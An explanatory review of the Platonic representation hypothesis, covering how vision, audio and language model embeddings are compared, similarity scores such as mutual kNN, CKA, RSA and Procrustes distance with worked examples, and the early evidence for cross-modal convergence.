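# Do Vision, Audio and Language Models Come to Share One Representation, and Does It Match Human Perception?

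## What does it mean for separately trained models to share a representation?

An artificial neural network turns its input, such as text, an image or a sound, into lists of numbers and does all its further work on those numbers. Researchers call each list a representation, or an embedding. Since the mid-2010s, they have compared representations from different networks to find out whether networks with different designs and training data organise the same things in the same way (Quanta Magazine, *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026). The early work dealt mostly with images. The question reached a wider audience when Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that models of text and models of images are converging on a common representation of the world. A related question is whether models organise things such as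 colours or musical tones in a way that resembles how people perceive them.

Suppose three models are trained separately, one only on images, one only on sound and one only on text. The first is given a photograph of a dog, the second a recording of its bark and the third the sentence "a dog barks". The image model starts from pixels, and the audio model typically starts from a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. The text model starts from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Although these inputs have nothing in common on the surface, the image model might place the dog photograph close to a photograph of a wolf and far from one of a bus, and the text model might do the same with sentences about dogs, wolves and buses. If that happened across thousands of items, it would be natural to say that the models share something.

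### From an input to a vector

A model's encoder converts each input into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Huh and colleagues define a representation as a function f that assigns a vector of n numbers to each input in some domain. Each number is the activation of one artificial neuron. The language models that Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared with vision models in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* use vectors of between 1,536 and 5,120 numbers.

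Each layer of an encoder transforms the output of the layer before it into a representation at "a higher, slightly more abstract level", as LeCun and colleagues put it in 2015 (quoted in Landau and Keren, 2026, *The Concept of Representation in ML*). In an image classifier, the early layers may respond to edges and the later ones to parts of objects. A model therefore has several representations of the dog photograph, one per layer, and anyone who compares two models has to choose which layers to compare.

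Within each layer, many current networks hold several vectors for a single input, one for each token of a sentence or patch of an image, so researchers must also choose how to reduce these to one. Herbst and colleagues use the vector at a special summary position for images and average over all the tokens for text. Ngo and Kim (2024), in *What Do Language Models Hear?*, wanted a text vector for the sound of an object. They fed in the phrase "the sound of" followed by the object's name, then averaged only over the tokens of the name to keep other words from interfering. Different choices give different vectors, so "the model's representation of a dog" depends on the method used to extract it.

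### Similarity tables in place of coordinates

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two of them, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network's computation unchanged. So if the seventeenth number is high for both the dog photograph in the image model and the dog sentence in the text model, we learn nothing from the match. The same problem arises when both models are trained on one kind of data. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that if one trains the same algorithm twice on the same data, the two vectors for "cat" will point in different directions, because each run starts from random values. Two models often do not even have the same number of neurons. Neuroscientists face the same obstacle with brains. *Representational geometry*, a review from that field, explains that comparing activity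 patterns directly requires deciding which unit in one system corresponds to which unit in the other, and that this generally takes a separate experiment.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes how to get around this by measuring how similar every pair of items is within each model, then comparing the two sets of similarities. A made-up example with two neurons per model shows why this works.

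| Item | Vector in model A | Vector in model B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| wolf | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| bus | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The two models give the same items different coordinates, and model B's vector for bus is identical to model A's vector for wolf. But the inner products within each model, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding the results, are the same: 0.96 for dog and wolf, 0.28 for dog and bus, and 0 for wolf and bus. They match because model B is model A rotated by a quarter turn, and rotation leaves every distance and angle unchanged.

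Huh and colleagues call the function that produces these numbers a kernel and write it K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩, where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. Computing the kernel for every pair of items gives the model's similarity structure, a table with one row and one column per item, however many neurons the model has. Alignment here means the degree to which two such tables agree, not whether an AI system follows human values. The AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky described the idea to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities". Tables from real models never match exactly, and researchers use several scores to measure how closely they match.

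A single photograph and a single sentence are not enough to test whether a vision model and a language model share a representation, because the test compares how items relate to one another within each model. It needs a set of items, and the researcher's choice of items can affect the result.

### Why the comparison needs pairs

Two image models are easy to compare because both can take the same photographs as input. An image model and a text model have no input in common, so researchers use paired data. Huh and colleagues used Wikipedia pictures and their captions, so the i-th row of the image table corresponds to the i-th picture and the i-th row of the text table to that picture's caption. Researchers then look for the pattern described in *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), that if a vision model encodes two pictures similarly, a language model also encodes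 their captions similarly. For sound, collections such as AudioCaps and Clotho pair recorded clips with written descriptions.

The pairs are used to line up the two tables after the models have been trained, not to train them. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, assume that matching rows hold matching inputs. To estimate what "no relationship" would look like, they shuffle the rows of one model's data, which removes the information about which caption goes with which picture but leaves both models unchanged.

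A pair is also a rough human judgement that two things belong together. The photograph shows the dog's breed, the lawn and the weather, which the sentence doesn't mention, and the sentence mentions a noise, which no photograph contains. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that the usual test sets match one picture with one caption, whereas in life a picture has many valid descriptions and a caption fits many pictures. Huh and colleagues themselves raise the problem of information that exists in only one modality. They doubt that language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and they ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They tentatively suggest that two representations can align only up to a limit, which depends on how much information the two inputs share and on each model's capacity.

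### Agreement that training puts there

Some models agree across modalities because their developers trained them to. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Its image encoder and text encoder learn together from a very large set of captioned pictures from the web. Training moves each picture's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The two encoders therefore share a single space, in which one can compare a photograph with a sentence directly, coordinate by coordinate.

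Mashiah, Talmon and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment*, distinguish this explicit alignment from implicit alignment, which appears between models whose training never rewarded it. The Platonic representation hypothesis concerns implicit alignment, the more puzzling kind. Ngo and Kim study a case in between. They leave an audio model and a language model unchanged, but use matched sounds and words to fit a linear map from each model's vectors into a common space. Any structure in the models still comes from their own training, but the mapping was fitted to matched pairs, so Ngo and Kim test it only on kinds of sound held out from the fitting.

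### What "unimodal" covers in practice

From here on, a unimodal model means one trained on a single kind of data. The field uses the term more loosely. Mashiah and colleagues list CLIP's image encoder as unimodal, presumably because it takes only images as input. Herbst and colleagues class CLIP as explicitly aligned, which fits its training better. Many prominent AI systems now handle images as well as text, so they do not qualify. For text, these studies therefore use language models such as the 21 that Herbst and colleagues tested, from the BLOOMZ, Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families.

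Even models that pass for unimodal differ a good deal in what else has reached them.

| Model | What it learns from | What comes in besides raw images or sound |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, MAE (images) | Pictures without labels | No words or labels |
| ImageNet classifiers (images) | Pictures with category labels | Human categories |
| AudioMAE (sound) | Spectrograms without labels | Recorded speech |
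| PANN (sound) | Clips with labels | Recorded speech, human categories |
| PaSST (sound) | Spectrograms with labels | Recorded speech, human categories, starting weights from an image model |

DINOv2 and MAE are self-supervised, so their training task comes from the data itself. DINOv2 learns to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same picture, and MAE learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture. A classifier isn't trained on sentences either, but it is given a label for every picture, and the labels are categories that people have words for. If a classifier and a language model both distinguish dogs from wolves, some of that agreement may come from the labels.

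The same goes for sound, but Ngo and Kim add that to label a clip, someone has to decide that a stretch of noise stands out enough to count as an event. They therefore expect classifiers to be closer to human hearing and self-supervised models to be closer to the physics of the signal. AudioMAE, the self-supervised model in their study, learns from AudioSet, a collection of about two million YouTube clips. Some of those clips contain people talking, so Ngo and Kim concede that the model's representation is arguably not fully independent of language. PaSST is even further from the ideal, because its training on sound starts from a network already trained to classify ImageNet pictures.

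Text is a special case because it carries information about sound to a language model, even if the model has never received audio. The people who wrote its training data could hear, and they described what they heard, such as dogs barking. Nobody could filter this information out, and the hypothesis relies on it.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues hypothesize that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are approaching "a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They picture a real world, Z, that gives rise to both images, X, and text, Y. On their view, a model trained on only X or only Y will end up with a representation of Z if it captures the regularities in its data well enough. By a representation of reality, they mean a representation of the joint distribution over the events that generate the data, or roughly,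 of which events tend to occur together. They expect larger models and more varied data and tasks to drive this convergence.

The Platonic representation hypothesis takes its name from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know outside objects only by the shadows they cast on a wall. In this analogy, the data streams are the shadows. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that a language model and a vision model would align because "they're both shadows of the same world."

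Huh and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from the older "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. Their hypothesis adds that this shared representation reflects the reality behind the data, which is why so much of the argument is about pairs of modalities. Two image models trained on the same pictures might become similar merely because both learned the quirks of that dataset. A vision model and a language model share no dataset, so their agreement would be better evidence that the similarity comes from something outside the data.

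Researchers have not settled what the models are supposed to converge on. Huh and colleagues derive one candidate mathematically for an idealised world and say that other assumptions could lead to different candidates. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, see no consensus on what the "Platonic object" is. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that convergence is underspecified, because two models could agree on which items belong together without agreeing on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower alternative, the "Aristotelian" hypothesis, under which models converge only on which items are near each other.

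### Three claims under one name

Koepke and colleagues observe that people usually cite the hypothesis in a broad, appealing form rather than the narrower one that Huh and colleagues tested. This is partly because people tend to combine three claims. The weakest is that models agree, meaning that their similarity tables match better than expected by chance. A stronger claim is that models converge, meaning that their agreement rises as they become larger or more capable. The strongest is that their shared structure is the structure of the world, or of the world as people perceive it.

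Ramidi and Scharp distinguish more finely between five theses: that a shared structure exists, that it is growing, that it is accurate, that its accuracy is growing, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. They read Huh and colleagues as defending all five without really distinguishing them. The last four theses presuppose the first, but the first implies very little about the others. Agreement between models could be real but have stopped rising years ago. It could also rise steadily while models converged on the same mistakes, or on habits common to photographers and caption writers.

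The claims also need different evidence. A careful comparison of two models can establish agreement. Showing convergence requires comparing a series of increasingly capable models, using a measure that does not itself favour the bigger ones. Showing what the shared structure reflects requires a standard outside the models, such as physical measurements or people's judgements of similarity.

A representation can meet one of those two standards without meeting the other. Ramidi and Scharp borrow an experiment from John Locke in which a person warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both in the same lukewarm water, which feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. The wavelengths of visible light run along a line from red to violet, yet people see red and violet as neighbours and arrange the hues in a circle. A model that reproduced the circle would match human perception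 but not the order of the wavelengths. Ramidi and Scharp also note that "dragon" and its Portuguese counterpart have similar neighbours in their two languages, such as the words for serpents and monsters, although there are no dragons for either word to represent.

Landau and Keren raise a more basic objection about the word "representation". Engineers use it for any internal encoding that a model can work with, which includes every vector in this section. Philosophers also require that a state be about something, and that some fact make it about that thing and not another. Suppose that in poor light a horse sets off the same internal state as a dog. Does the state represent dogs, and so misrepresent the horse, or does it represent dogs-or-badly-lit-horses? Even if two models had identical similarity tables, errors included, the tables would not answer this question. Landau and Keren therefore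 separate a modest reading of the hypothesis, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data, from a strong one, that they are recovering the structure of reality itself. They argue that alignment alone cannot establish the strong reading.

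## How is agreement between two models measured?

Every score of agreement starts from n paired items, such as 1,024 pictures and their captions. Each model produces one vector per item, and these vectors form two tables, X and Y, with one row per item and one column per neuron. The scores differ in how they reduce X and Y to a single number, and two models can agree perfectly by one score and only moderately by another.

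### What should not count as a difference

A score should stay the same when a representation changes only in ways that don't matter. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the changes researchers usually mean, which include reordering the neurons, rotating all the vectors, multiplying every number by the same factor, and shifting every item by the same vector. Researchers call a score invariant to any change that doesn't affect it.

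Kornblith and colleagues argue that a score should not be invariant to linear maps that stretch some directions more than others, even though the next layer of a network could undo any such map that is invertible. They prove that a score with this invariance cannot tell representations apart once these have at least as many neurons as there are items and the items' vectors are linearly independent, because a linear map can then move the items into almost any arrangement. This is a practical problem, since many of the language models that researchers compare on 1,024 items have several thousand neurons per layer. They add that the stretching carries information, because networks trained from different random starting points develop representations that vary most along similar directions.

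### A six-item example

Suppose two models have only one neuron each. Each item's vector is then a single number, and the distance between two items is the difference between their numbers. The values here are invented.

| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 3 |
| wolf | 1 | 1 |
| fox | 3 | 0 |
| car | 30 | 39 |
| van | 34 | 34 |
| bus | 39 | 30 |

Both models keep the animals well apart from the vehicles, but model B reverses the order within each group. Dog and bus, the two items furthest apart in model A, are therefore the closest animal and vehicle in model B.

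### Scores that count shared neighbours

Mutual kNN, the score behind the main results of Huh and colleagues, depends only on which items are closest to each other. For each item i, one lists its k nearest neighbours in each model, N_A(i) and N_B(i), leaving out the item itself, and counts the items that are on both lists. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

mutual kNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

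In the example with k = 2, dog's nearest neighbours are wolf and fox in both models, car's are van and bus, and the other four items also have the same neighbours in both. Mutual kNN is therefore 1, although 12 of the 15 distances differ between the models. The score does not change under rotation, uniform scaling or any other change that leaves each item with the same k nearest neighbours, in any order.

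Huh and colleagues turned to this score after CKA, which compares whole similarity tables, showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They considered CKA too strict for their purpose because the exact similarity between a model's representations of two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That argument is reasonable, but they chose the measure knowing that a stricter one gave a weaker result.

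Even unrelated models share some neighbours by chance. If N_B(i) were k items drawn at random from the other n − 1, it would contain each of item i's neighbours in model A with probability k/(n − 1). The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1), as Gröger and colleagues prove for independent representations. In the example, this chance level is 2/5, so a score of 0.4 would not be evidence of agreement. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

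Jaccard similarity, one of the scores in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023), is closely related to mutual kNN. It divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct items across both lists. Two lists of ten with five items in common would score 0.5 by mutual kNN but 0.33 by Jaccard similarity, so it helps to know which one a study used.

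Cycle-kNN involves a round trip. Starting from item i, one finds its k nearest neighbours in Y, then looks up the k nearest neighbours of each of those in X. If item i turns up among them, it passes, and the score is the share of items that pass:

cycle-kNN(X → Y) = (1/n) × the number of items i for which i ∈ N_X(j) for at least one j ∈ N_Y(i)

Every item in the example passes, so the score is again 1. Unlike the other scores here, cycle-kNN can change if you swap the two models. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this asymmetry in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* to argue that convergence has a direction.

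The formula for cycle-kNN suggests that it is often easier to satisfy than mutual kNN, although Gröger and colleagues describe it as stricter. A single successful return is enough, so with k = 10 and 1,024 items, roughly 9% of items would pass by chance, compared with an expected mutual kNN score of 1%. Zhang and colleagues also report higher cycle-kNN scores for real pairs of a vision model and a language model, averaging 0.577 and 0.566 in the two directions, compared with 0.385 for mutual kNN.

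### Scores that use all the items at once

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. One lists the distances between all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of items in each model, in the same order, and calculates the correlation between the two lists:

RSA = ρ(d_A, d_B)

Here d_A and d_B are the lists of distances, and ρ is usually Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank. The example has 15 distances. The distance between fox and car is the seventh smallest in model A and the fifteenth smallest in model B, and the reverse is true for dog and bus. The squared differences in rank add up to 244 over all 15 pairs, so the RSA is 1 − (6 × 244)/(15 × 224), or 0.56. The models have identical neighbours but disagree about which animals are closest to which vehicles, and RSA gives the distances between animals and vehicles the same weight as the others.

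RSA uses only the ranks of the distances, so any change that preserves their order leaves it the same. Which other changes leave it the same depends on how distance is measured. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* notes that rotation and uniform scaling do not affect cosine similarity, while rotation and shifts do not affect Euclidean distance. Some researchers replace the rank correlation with a Pearson correlation, as *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) does, so that the relative sizes of the distances matter as well as their order. Two studies that both report "RSA" may therefore have calculated different things.

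Linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA, starts by centring the data, which means subtracting each neuron's average over all the items. One then computes each model's table of inner products, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and compares the tables:

linear CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. The first expression is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each treated as one long vector. The second gives the same number by comparing every neuron of one model with every neuron of the other. Kornblith and colleagues used this identity to connect comparing items with comparing neurons. Linear CKA runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change when either model's representation is rotated, shifted or uniformly scaled.

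With one neuron per model, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns of numbers, which is 0.90 in the example. It is much higher than RSA because most of the variation in both models comes from the gap between animals and vehicles, on which they agree. If the vehicles moved 17 units closer to the animals in both models, the neighbours and the order of the distances would not change, so mutual kNN would still be 1 and RSA 0.56, but linear CKA would fall to 0.62.

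Real models show a similar effect. Koepke and colleagues compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA-3B on ImageNet pictures with long captions. The three largest directions of variation made up 80% of the weight in CKA but only 27% and 31% of the variance in the two models. A high CKA score therefore mostly indicates agreement on a few broad distinctions.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance works with the vectors themselves. One rotates or reflects one model's vectors until they lie as close as possible to the other's, then measures how far apart they still are:

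Procrustes distance = min ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q

A distance of 0 means a perfect match. The calculation requires X and Y to have the same number of columns, so for most pairs of models a researcher must first convert them to a common size. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) points out that the definition does not specify that size. Shifting or scaling the vectors also changes the distance unless the researcher centres and normalises them first. According to *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), the distance lies between 0 and 2 for normalised vectors, so it can exceed 1.

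Gröger and colleagues convert the distance into a similarity by dividing it by the overall size of the centred Y and subtracting the result from 1. In the example, no reflection brings the two sets of numbers closer. The distance is √180, or about 13.4, and the similarity is 0.67.

The Procrustes distance is also a metric in the mathematical sense, so the distance between two models is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. This matters when grouping models by similarity. CKA lacks this property, but *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) shows that the arccosine of CKA has it.

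| Score | What leaves it unchanged | What it mainly depends on | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual kNN | Any change that keeps the k nearest items | Which items are closest | 1 |
| Cycle-kNN | Any change that keeps the k nearest items | Whether a neighbour leads back to the item | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, shifts, uniform scaling | The largest directions of variation | 0.90 |
| Procrustes similarity | Rotation and, after centring, shifts | The positions of the items | 0.67 |
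| RSA (Spearman) | Any change that keeps the order of the distances | The order of all distances | 0.56 |

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks the underlying comparisons by strictness. If two models agree exactly on all distances, they also agree on the order of the distances, and if they agree on the order, they agree on every item's neighbours. The reverse does not hold, as the example shows. Shi and colleagues argue that some of the conflicting conclusions about the Platonic representation hypothesis come from using scores of different strictness on the same kinds of models. Their ranking applies only to exact agreement. When agreement is partial, a stricter comparison need not give a lower score, so a CKA of 0.6 does not indicate more or less agreement than a mutual kNN of 0.4.

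### Choices that move the score

Two researchers who use the same score on the same models can get different results if they turn each caption into a single vector in different ways. Huh and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of the caption. When they used only the last token, they found no strong sign of alignment. When they placed the caption in a prompt that asked the model to complete "This is an image of a", and then used the last token, the trend was similar to that from averaging, with slightly lower scores. They also capped activations above the 95th percentile, because networks of the kind they studied tend to produce a few extreme values.

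The score also depends on which layers are compared. Since it was unclear which layers would match, Huh and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of vision and language layers and reported the highest. For models with 24 and 32 layers, this would be the highest of 768 scores. Taking the maximum is a sensible way to find out whether any layer of one model resembles any layer of the other. But the highest of many scores tends to be high even for unrelated models, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

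The score also depends on k. Koepke and colleagues measured mutual kNN between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions, and got 0.135 with k = 10 but only 0.058 with k = 1. Chance agreement also rises with k, so the higher score is about 14 times what chance would give, while the lower one is nearly 60 times. If k is n − 1, every list contains all the other items and any two models score 1.

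Whether an item counts as a near neighbour also depends on the gallery, the set of items a researcher searches for neighbours. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of a gallery of 1,024 items, but the closest 0.001% of a gallery of a million. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the ratio of k to the number of items as the scale of the comparison. Scores from galleries of different sizes measure agreement at different levels of detail, even if k is the same.

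The choice of items may matter more than any of this. Khaous and Wisniewski studied vowels because their correct arrangement is known independently of the models. Phoneticians can place vowels on a plane by measuring the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. Using recordings in fifteen languages, they calculated by RSA how well 27 representations matched that plane. Pre-trained models did better than simple acoustic features that involve no learning, by 0.0545. But comparing a different set of vowel categories, while keeping the number of categories fixed, changed the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, whereas going from five categories to 28 changed it by only 0.005.

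These were averages over many recordings of each vowel, so the effect might be smaller or larger for individual pictures and captions. The effect still suggests that a result from one set of items needs to be repeated on other sets, and that adding more items of the same kind is not a substitute.

### What counts as a high score

The meaning of a similarity score depends on the task, so 0.5 can't be read as halfway to perfect agreement. In the vowel study, Khaous and Wisniewski got an RSA score of almost exactly 1 when they compared the vowel plane with itself, and pre-trained speech and audio models had a median of 0.90. But networks with random weights reached 0.50, and a model trained only on images reached 0.33. On this task, then, 0.5 is roughly what a network's architecture gives without any training, though the same score could be impressive on another task. Gröger and colleagues also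 acknowledge that similarity scores have no true scale to check them against.

Researchers therefore need reference points. They can get a low one by shuffling the pairs and recomputing the score, and a high one by comparing two models of the same modality. Two vision models, for example, receive the same pictures, so any shortfall from 1 comes from differences between the models and from how strict the score is. Their agreement serves as a rough ceiling, because there is little reason to expect a vision model and a language model, which receive different inputs, to agree more closely.

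Zhang and colleagues made such a comparison for 22 vision models and 29 language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions. They used ten neighbours for mutual kNN.

| Models compared | Average CKA | Average mutual kNN |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.904 | 0.562 |
| Two vision models | 0.857 | 0.502 |
| A vision model and a language model | 0.410 | 0.385 |

Even two language models that process the same captions share only a little over half of their nearest neighbours on average. A mutual kNN score of 0.385 between vision and language is about three quarters of the score between two vision models. With CKA, the vision-language score is less than half of the score between two vision models. The measured gap therefore depends on the metric, even when scores are compared with a within-vision ceiling.

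Raw scores are also hard to compare between studies. The average of 0.385 is nearly three times the 0.135 that Koepke and colleagues found for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, although both studies used mutual kNN with ten neighbours and 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. The choice of models probably explains part of the gap, and differences in preprocessing may explain some of the rest. Comparing a cross-modal score with a ceiling from the same study is safer.

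The ceiling depends on the models and the pictures used. In the ImageNet tests by Koepke and colleagues, RSA was about 0.95 for vision models from the same family, but about 0.82 for DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. Mutual kNN between vision models ranged from 0.48 to 0.68 with one picture per ImageNet category. With twenty per category, it rose to between 0.73 and 0.82, because each picture's nearest neighbours were then mostly from its own category, and the models agreed on those.

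Captions have a similar effect on the language side. When Koepke and colleagues gave language models detailed captions for the Wikipedia pictures, RSA between the models ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. With the original, much shorter captions, it fell to 0.75 for a pair from different families. Some of the disagreement between a vision model and a language model may therefore come from captions that contain too little information for even two language models to agree.

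## What first suggested that vision and language models converge?

The idea that separately trained networks might end up alike is about ten years older than the Platonic representation hypothesis, and it began with experiments on vision models alone. Those experiments and the cross-modal ones of 2024 are the original evidence for the hypothesis. Later work has changed how the results are interpreted. Gröger and colleagues corrected the scores for model size, and Koepke and colleagues tested larger galleries.

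### Swapping layers between vision networks

In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) combined parts of two networks to test whether the networks had learned similar things. They kept the later layers of AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and replaced its early layers with those of another network. They joined the two parts with a "stitching layer", a simple linear map trained to convert the other network's activations into a form AlexNet's later layers could use. If the combined network still classifies pictures well, the replacement layers must supply much the same information as the originals.

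AlexNet's first guess was wrong for 43% of test pictures. Replacing its first two layers with those of a network trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, raised the error to only 47%, but replacing the first five raised it to 65%. With layers from a second network trained on ImageNet, the errors were 46% and 50%, respectively. Early layers were therefore largely interchangeable even between networks trained on different pictures, but later layers depended more on what the network had learned to classify.

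*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) used the same method to test whether all successful networks end up with similar internal representations (the "Anna Karenina" scenario) or each develops its own, incompatible with the others (the "snowflakes" scenario). Stitching self-supervised networks to networks of the same design trained with labels raised the error by at most about 5 percentage points. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 pictures improved a network trained on 10,000. Layers from a wider network (one with more neurons per layer) also improved a narrower one, but the reverse swap did not help. The better networks seemed to have a better version of the same representation.

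However, stitching is a lenient test. In a smaller experiment by Bansal and colleagues, swapping layers between a self-supervised and a supervised network lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, yet CKA between the two ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. The stitching layer can discard anything the later layers don't need, while CKA counts everything. Bansal and colleagues see this as an advantage, because useless features shouldn't count as a difference. But a successful stitch therefore shows only that one network contains what the other needs for a particular task, and the two could still differ in which pictures they represent as similar.

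### Larger networks resemble each other more

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) also linked similarity to size in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. They trained groups of five image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points, and varied the width between groups from a quarter of the standard design to seven times as wide. They compared the networks with a score based on canonical correlation, which finds the directions in two representations that match best. Wider networks were more similar to one another and more accurate, with a correlation of −0.96 between test accuracy and the distance between networks.

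Kornblith and colleagues found the same pattern with CKA, which approached 1 as networks became wider. They also found that networks trained on two different sets of small pictures, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, had similar early layers. Untrained networks were much less similar to the trained ones, so the resemblance came from training and not just from the networks' shared design.

One result from Morcos and colleagues fits less well with the Anna Karenina scenario. They trained 200 networks with the same design on the same pictures, varying the starting points and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. The networks fell into five distinct groups that corresponded to the learning rates, even though many reached similar accuracy, so good performance alone did not lead to a single solution.

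### Comparing 78 vision models

Huh and colleagues extended this work to a much more varied set of vision models. They tested 78 models on 19 image classification tasks from a benchmark that measures how well a representation transfers to new problems. They left each model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its vectors. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They then grouped the models by performance and measured mutual kNN within each group, using 1,000 pictures from Places-365 and ten neighbours.

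Huh and colleagues found that models that solved more tasks were more aligned with each other. On a map that placed similar models close together, the strong models formed a tight cluster and the weak ones were scattered.

The strong models may have been alike for reasons other than competence. Of the 78 models, 17 were vision transformers, a modern design, trained in several ways on real pictures. Another 60 were older convolutional networks, most of them trained on small or synthetic datasets, including images generated by simple programs, and one was an untrained network. The strong models were probably mostly transformers, so they would also have shared a design and learned from the same kind of pictures. Comparing all 78 models cannot separate these causes, but it does show that the strong models were alike despite different training tasks, since some had learned from labels, some from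 captions and some from pictures alone.

### Comparing language models with vision models

The experiment that made the hypothesis famous compared models with no training data in common. Huh and colleagues used language models of various sizes from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and vision transformers that included ImageNet classifiers, MAE, DINOv2 and CLIP. They gave the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the matching captions, then calculated mutual kNN with k = 10 for the best-matching pair of layers.

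Language models that were better at predicting text aligned more closely with vision models. The relationship was roughly linear when skill at prediction was measured as 1 minus bits per byte, the average number of bits still needed to reconstruct each byte of a text using the model's predictions. Better models need fewer bits and so score higher. Alignment also rose with the quality of the vision model, so the most capable language and vision models tended to agree most.

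CLIP's image encoder aligned with the language models more closely than the other vision models did, as expected of a model that learned from captions. More surprisingly, its alignment fell after further training on a narrower task, classifying ImageNet pictures. So additional training doesn't always bring a vision model closer to language, and Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among models that have to do well at many tasks.

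The trend also depended on how many neighbours the score counted. Huh and colleagues tried a version of CKA that includes only pairs of items that are near neighbours in both models. When they counted few neighbours, alignment rose consistently with language skill. The trend became less clear as they raised the number towards all 1,024 items, where the score becomes ordinary CKA. This was an early hint that any convergence was more in which items are close together than in the whole table of similarities.

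### How large is the effect?

The highest scores in the cross-modal comparison were only about 0.16 out of 1. At that score, a picture and its caption shared an average of about 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours.

The best pairs of models shared about 16 times as many neighbours as unrelated models would, given a chance level of about 0.01. Choosing the best pair of layers raises the chance level, but probably not by enough to explain the result. If the neighbour lists were random, the highest of several hundred scores would typically be about 0.013. In real lists, some items are neighbours of many others, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.

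It is harder to say whether 0.16 is a lot. Huh and colleagues ask, without settling the question, whether the remaining gap is "noise" or a sign of "major differences left to explain". Part of the gap must come from the captions, which omit most of what a picture shows, and part from the strictness of the score, since even two models given the same inputs don't choose all the same neighbours. Two models could therefore score low and still agree substantially on broader categories. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap these two causes explain, and a score of 0.16 doesn't justify saying that models have the same representation. The evidence for convergence was the upward trend in scores, which were still far from full agreement at their highest.

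### Captions and downstream tasks

If captions limit the score, more detailed captions should raise it. Huh and colleagues tested this using pictures with very long descriptions. They asked a language model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, to summarise each description in a given number of words while keeping as much of the important visual information as possible. They compared the language models' representations of these summaries with the vision models' representations of the pictures. Average alignment rose as the summaries became longer.

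This supports the idea that two models can agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information. Huh and colleagues call the test preliminary, and it has a weakness because longer summaries contain more words as well as more visual detail, and averaging over more words might itself give a more stable vector. A comparison with equally long captions full of irrelevant text would have separated the two effects. Herbst and colleagues have since found that alignment tracks model performance only when the captions are clean and informative enough.

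Huh and colleagues also tested whether a language model's alignment with vision predicts how well it does on tasks without pictures. They measured each language model's alignment with DINOv2 and compared it with the model's scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. They added newer models for this test, including LLaMA3, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral. HellaSwag scores rose linearly with alignment. GSM8K scores followed a pattern that Huh and colleagues liken to emergence, in which an ability appears only once models pass a certain level.

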